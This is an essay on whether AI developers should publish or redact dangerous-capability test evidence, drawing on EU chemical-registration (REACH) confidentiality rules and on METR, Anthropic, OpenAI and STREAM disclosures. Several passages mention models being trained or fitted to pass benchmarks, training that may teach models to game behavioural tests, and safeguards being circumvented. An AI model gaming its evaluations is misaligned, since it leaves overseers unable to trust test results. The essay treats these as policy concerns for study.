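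A leak could also make a dangerous model look safe. If the developer of the model that scored 66% trained it to refuse those 60 questions, and it still answered 66% of the rest, its score would fall to about 46%. Someone who asked a slightly different question would still get the same help as before. This second error is worse, and a developer in a hurry to release a model has more reason to make it.

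There is some evidence that companies fit their models to tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that companies had sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on a specific benchmark. That research concerned general abilities, and McCaslin and colleagues say only that similar problems might arise in safety testing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that when models are tested for whether they behave as their developers intend, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught them to game the tests. Neither source shows that questions from a dangerous-capability test have leaked, so the case for secrecy rests on a plausible mechanism and on what companies have done with other benchmarks.

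A developer can reduce the problem by publishing the procedure for writing questions instead of the questions. *Deep Ignorance* did something close to this. It built a 1,000-question test by giving an AI model passages from biology papers and asking for difficult multiple-choice questions, and it published the prompt with redactions. Another laboratory could use such a prompt with new papers to make a test of similar difficulty. For biology, however, a detailed enough procedure could itself be hazardous.

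### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

Under ECHA's tests, helping a competitor would count as commercial harm. In AI it may also harm the public, since faster progress could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to avoid accelerating other developers. A company that sincerely wants the industry to slow down would make the same redactions as one that only wants to stay ahead, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the redactions.

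Cotra, who works at METR, offers some evidence that rivals learn from these documents. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about safety training and monitoring. She says competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But she finds that the documents usually lack the detail that would make them more useful.

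This is evidence that know-how spreads through publication, but her examples are of safety know-how, which the public should want rivals to have. No one knows how much, if at all, a published capability report has sped up a competitor's research. The risk also varies a lot within the report. The developer's training methods could save a rival months of work, but knowing that its model answered 66% of some virology questions, or how experts graded the answers, would not.

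Prompting methods are harder to classify, because a good way of getting a model to use its full abilities in a test may also make a better product. Cotra wants evaluators to share as much evidence as possible, but acknowledges that METR did not publish its prompts or code with a recent report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR did publish an appendix on its methods. For the virus test, a developer could likewise report that the model had web access and ten attempts per question, but withhold the prompts.

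### What have outsiders found?

Outsiders have found faults in developers' evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and in May it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about them. METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

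For an updated review, Anthropic gave METR the list of survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants. METR had already seen five passages missing from the public version, so it had more information than an ordinary reader. But a robust summary would normally give a survey's sample size and wording, and any statistician could have used those to raise much the same objections.

In another case, METR made recommendations on the experiments OpenAI ran to assess the dangers of gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. METR published details of its recommendations in October 2025, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

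People who have only the public documents mostly find gaps. McCaslin and colleagues collect several from earlier studies of model reports:

- A developer may say that its model beat the average human without saying which humans it tested.
- It may report a low score without showing whether the model lacked the ability or the developer failed to bring it out.
- It may test a model only with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a way around them.

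Readers of REACH dossiers also find gaps much more easily than hidden errors.

Publication also helps people compare developers, provided it includes the method. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares its models with three Chinese ones on long questions about biological threats. It reports that all of them seemed able to combine information on every stage of creating such a threat. But only OpenAI's models could browse the web during the test. OpenAI disclosed this, so readers know not to make much of a small difference in scores. Under REACH's rules, a developer could publish the scores and ask to withhold the method.

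OpenAI used another AI model to grade the answers and checked its agreement with a biosecurity expert. The card's passage on this test does not give the rate of agreement, although publishing it would reveal nothing about biology.

A comparison between companies is more reliable if one body assesses them all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

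The argument that publication would build public trust has less evidence behind it. McCaslin and colleagues cite surveys in which the public and experts support testing advanced models and reporting the results clearly. But people can want publication without trusting developers more because of it, and a report of a 66% score on a virus test might well alarm them. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases support outside checks more than they support the claim that trust would rise. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence lets people judge the evaluators too, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

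### Public results with protected detail

The STREAM standard is the closest proposal to REACH's division between results and summaries. Its 28 criteria cover topics such as the number of questions, the grading, the comparison with humans and the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

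STREAM also asks for at least one sample question and answer, with major parts removed if necessary. Its invented example omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see that the question requires a detailed protocol and is of about average difficulty for the test. ECHA's public names for chemicals work in much the same way.

To apply this device to AI, a regulator would need a common form. ECHA can separate results from summaries automatically because every registrant fills in the same fields, but AI developers each design their own reports. STREAM's checklist could be the basis of such a form, although its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. The checklist also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test. ECHA's completeness check has a similar weakness.

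A second requirement is a duty to test. METR has acknowledged that demanding more disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary of METR's proposal. REACH limits this problem by prescribing a set of tests for each tonnage band. If AI developers could choose their own tests but had to publish every result, the developer in the example would have been better off not asking the 200 questions.

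### Visible marks where text is missing

Marks showing where information was removed are the easiest device to copy, and some researchers and evaluators already use them. *Deep Ignorance* shows its redactions in red. STREAM's sample answer gives the kind and approximate length of each missing passage, such as four steps of a protocol in about 600 words. METR's Frontier Risk Report states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That statement is more useful than black bars because readers can learn from it whether the gaps matter, though they have to trust METR's judgment.

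ECHA also marks what a company never supplied, which it can do only because the dossier format lists every possible entry. Most AI reports have no such list, so a reader can't tell whether the developer ran a missing test and left it out or never ran it. With a standard checklist, a developer could mark each test as published, withheld or not done. In the virus example, a journalist or regulator would ask about a test marked "withheld", and probably should also ask about one marked "not done".

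### A body other than the company that rules on claims

Existing proposals give outsiders a weaker role than ECHA's. The independent body in STREAM vouches for the details it has seen but does not decide whether the public should see them. METR has compared redacted and unredacted texts since at least October 2025, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* drew on both. According to PulseAugur, METR has also suggested tiers of disclosure, in which developers share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The tiers specify who may see the evidence, but someone still has to assign each item to a tier.

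A body with ECHA's power to reject confidentiality claims would need legal authority and different criteria. It would have to judge whether publication would help an attacker, spoil a test or speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, and weigh those risks against readers' need for the information. An official can judge a chemical company's commercial reasons for secrecy from a single page, but judging whether a paragraph about viruses is dangerous takes a biologist with the right security clearance, and few biologists have one.

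The body would also need strong security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A regulator that stored every developer's transcripts would be a much more attractive target than METR.

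The regulator could read the transcripts at the developer's offices and keep only its own notes, much as ECHA leaves most study reports with the companies. The drawback, as with those study reports, would be that the public could not obtain the transcripts through an access request.

### Fees and expiry dates

ECHA's fees are too small compared with the cost of training a model to make a difference to a large AI developer. A fee tied to revenue might discourage unnecessary confidentiality claims, but it would be perverse to charge a developer for removing instructions that nobody should publish. Any fee should therefore apply only to commercial claims. Such a fee does not seem to have any prominent advocates in AI.

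Expiry dates are more promising, though REACH's six years for some chemical names would be far too long for most AI secrets. A better model is an option that few readers of ECHA's manual will have noticed. A company can ask for confidentiality until a specified event, and not just until a date. For the virus report, a regulator could set a different event for each item:

| Item | When secrecy could end |
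|---|---|
| Range for training compute | When the developer releases a successor |
| Prompting methods | When rivals commonly use the same methods |
| Harmless test questions | When the developer retires the test |
| A weakness in the filter | When the developer has fixed it |
| Details of dangerous laboratory work | Only after a review by specialists |

Developers may retire tests quite often. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning they could no longer measure improvement. Publishing the questions from such a test would do the developer little harm, but answers to biological questions can still be dangerous when every new model can produce them.

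The same commentary describes a late disclosure about safeguards. Anthropic revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that screens for dangerous content) and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Announcing such a gap while it is open would help attackers, but after the developer has closed it, users and regulators can learn how long they relied on a safeguard that was not fully working.
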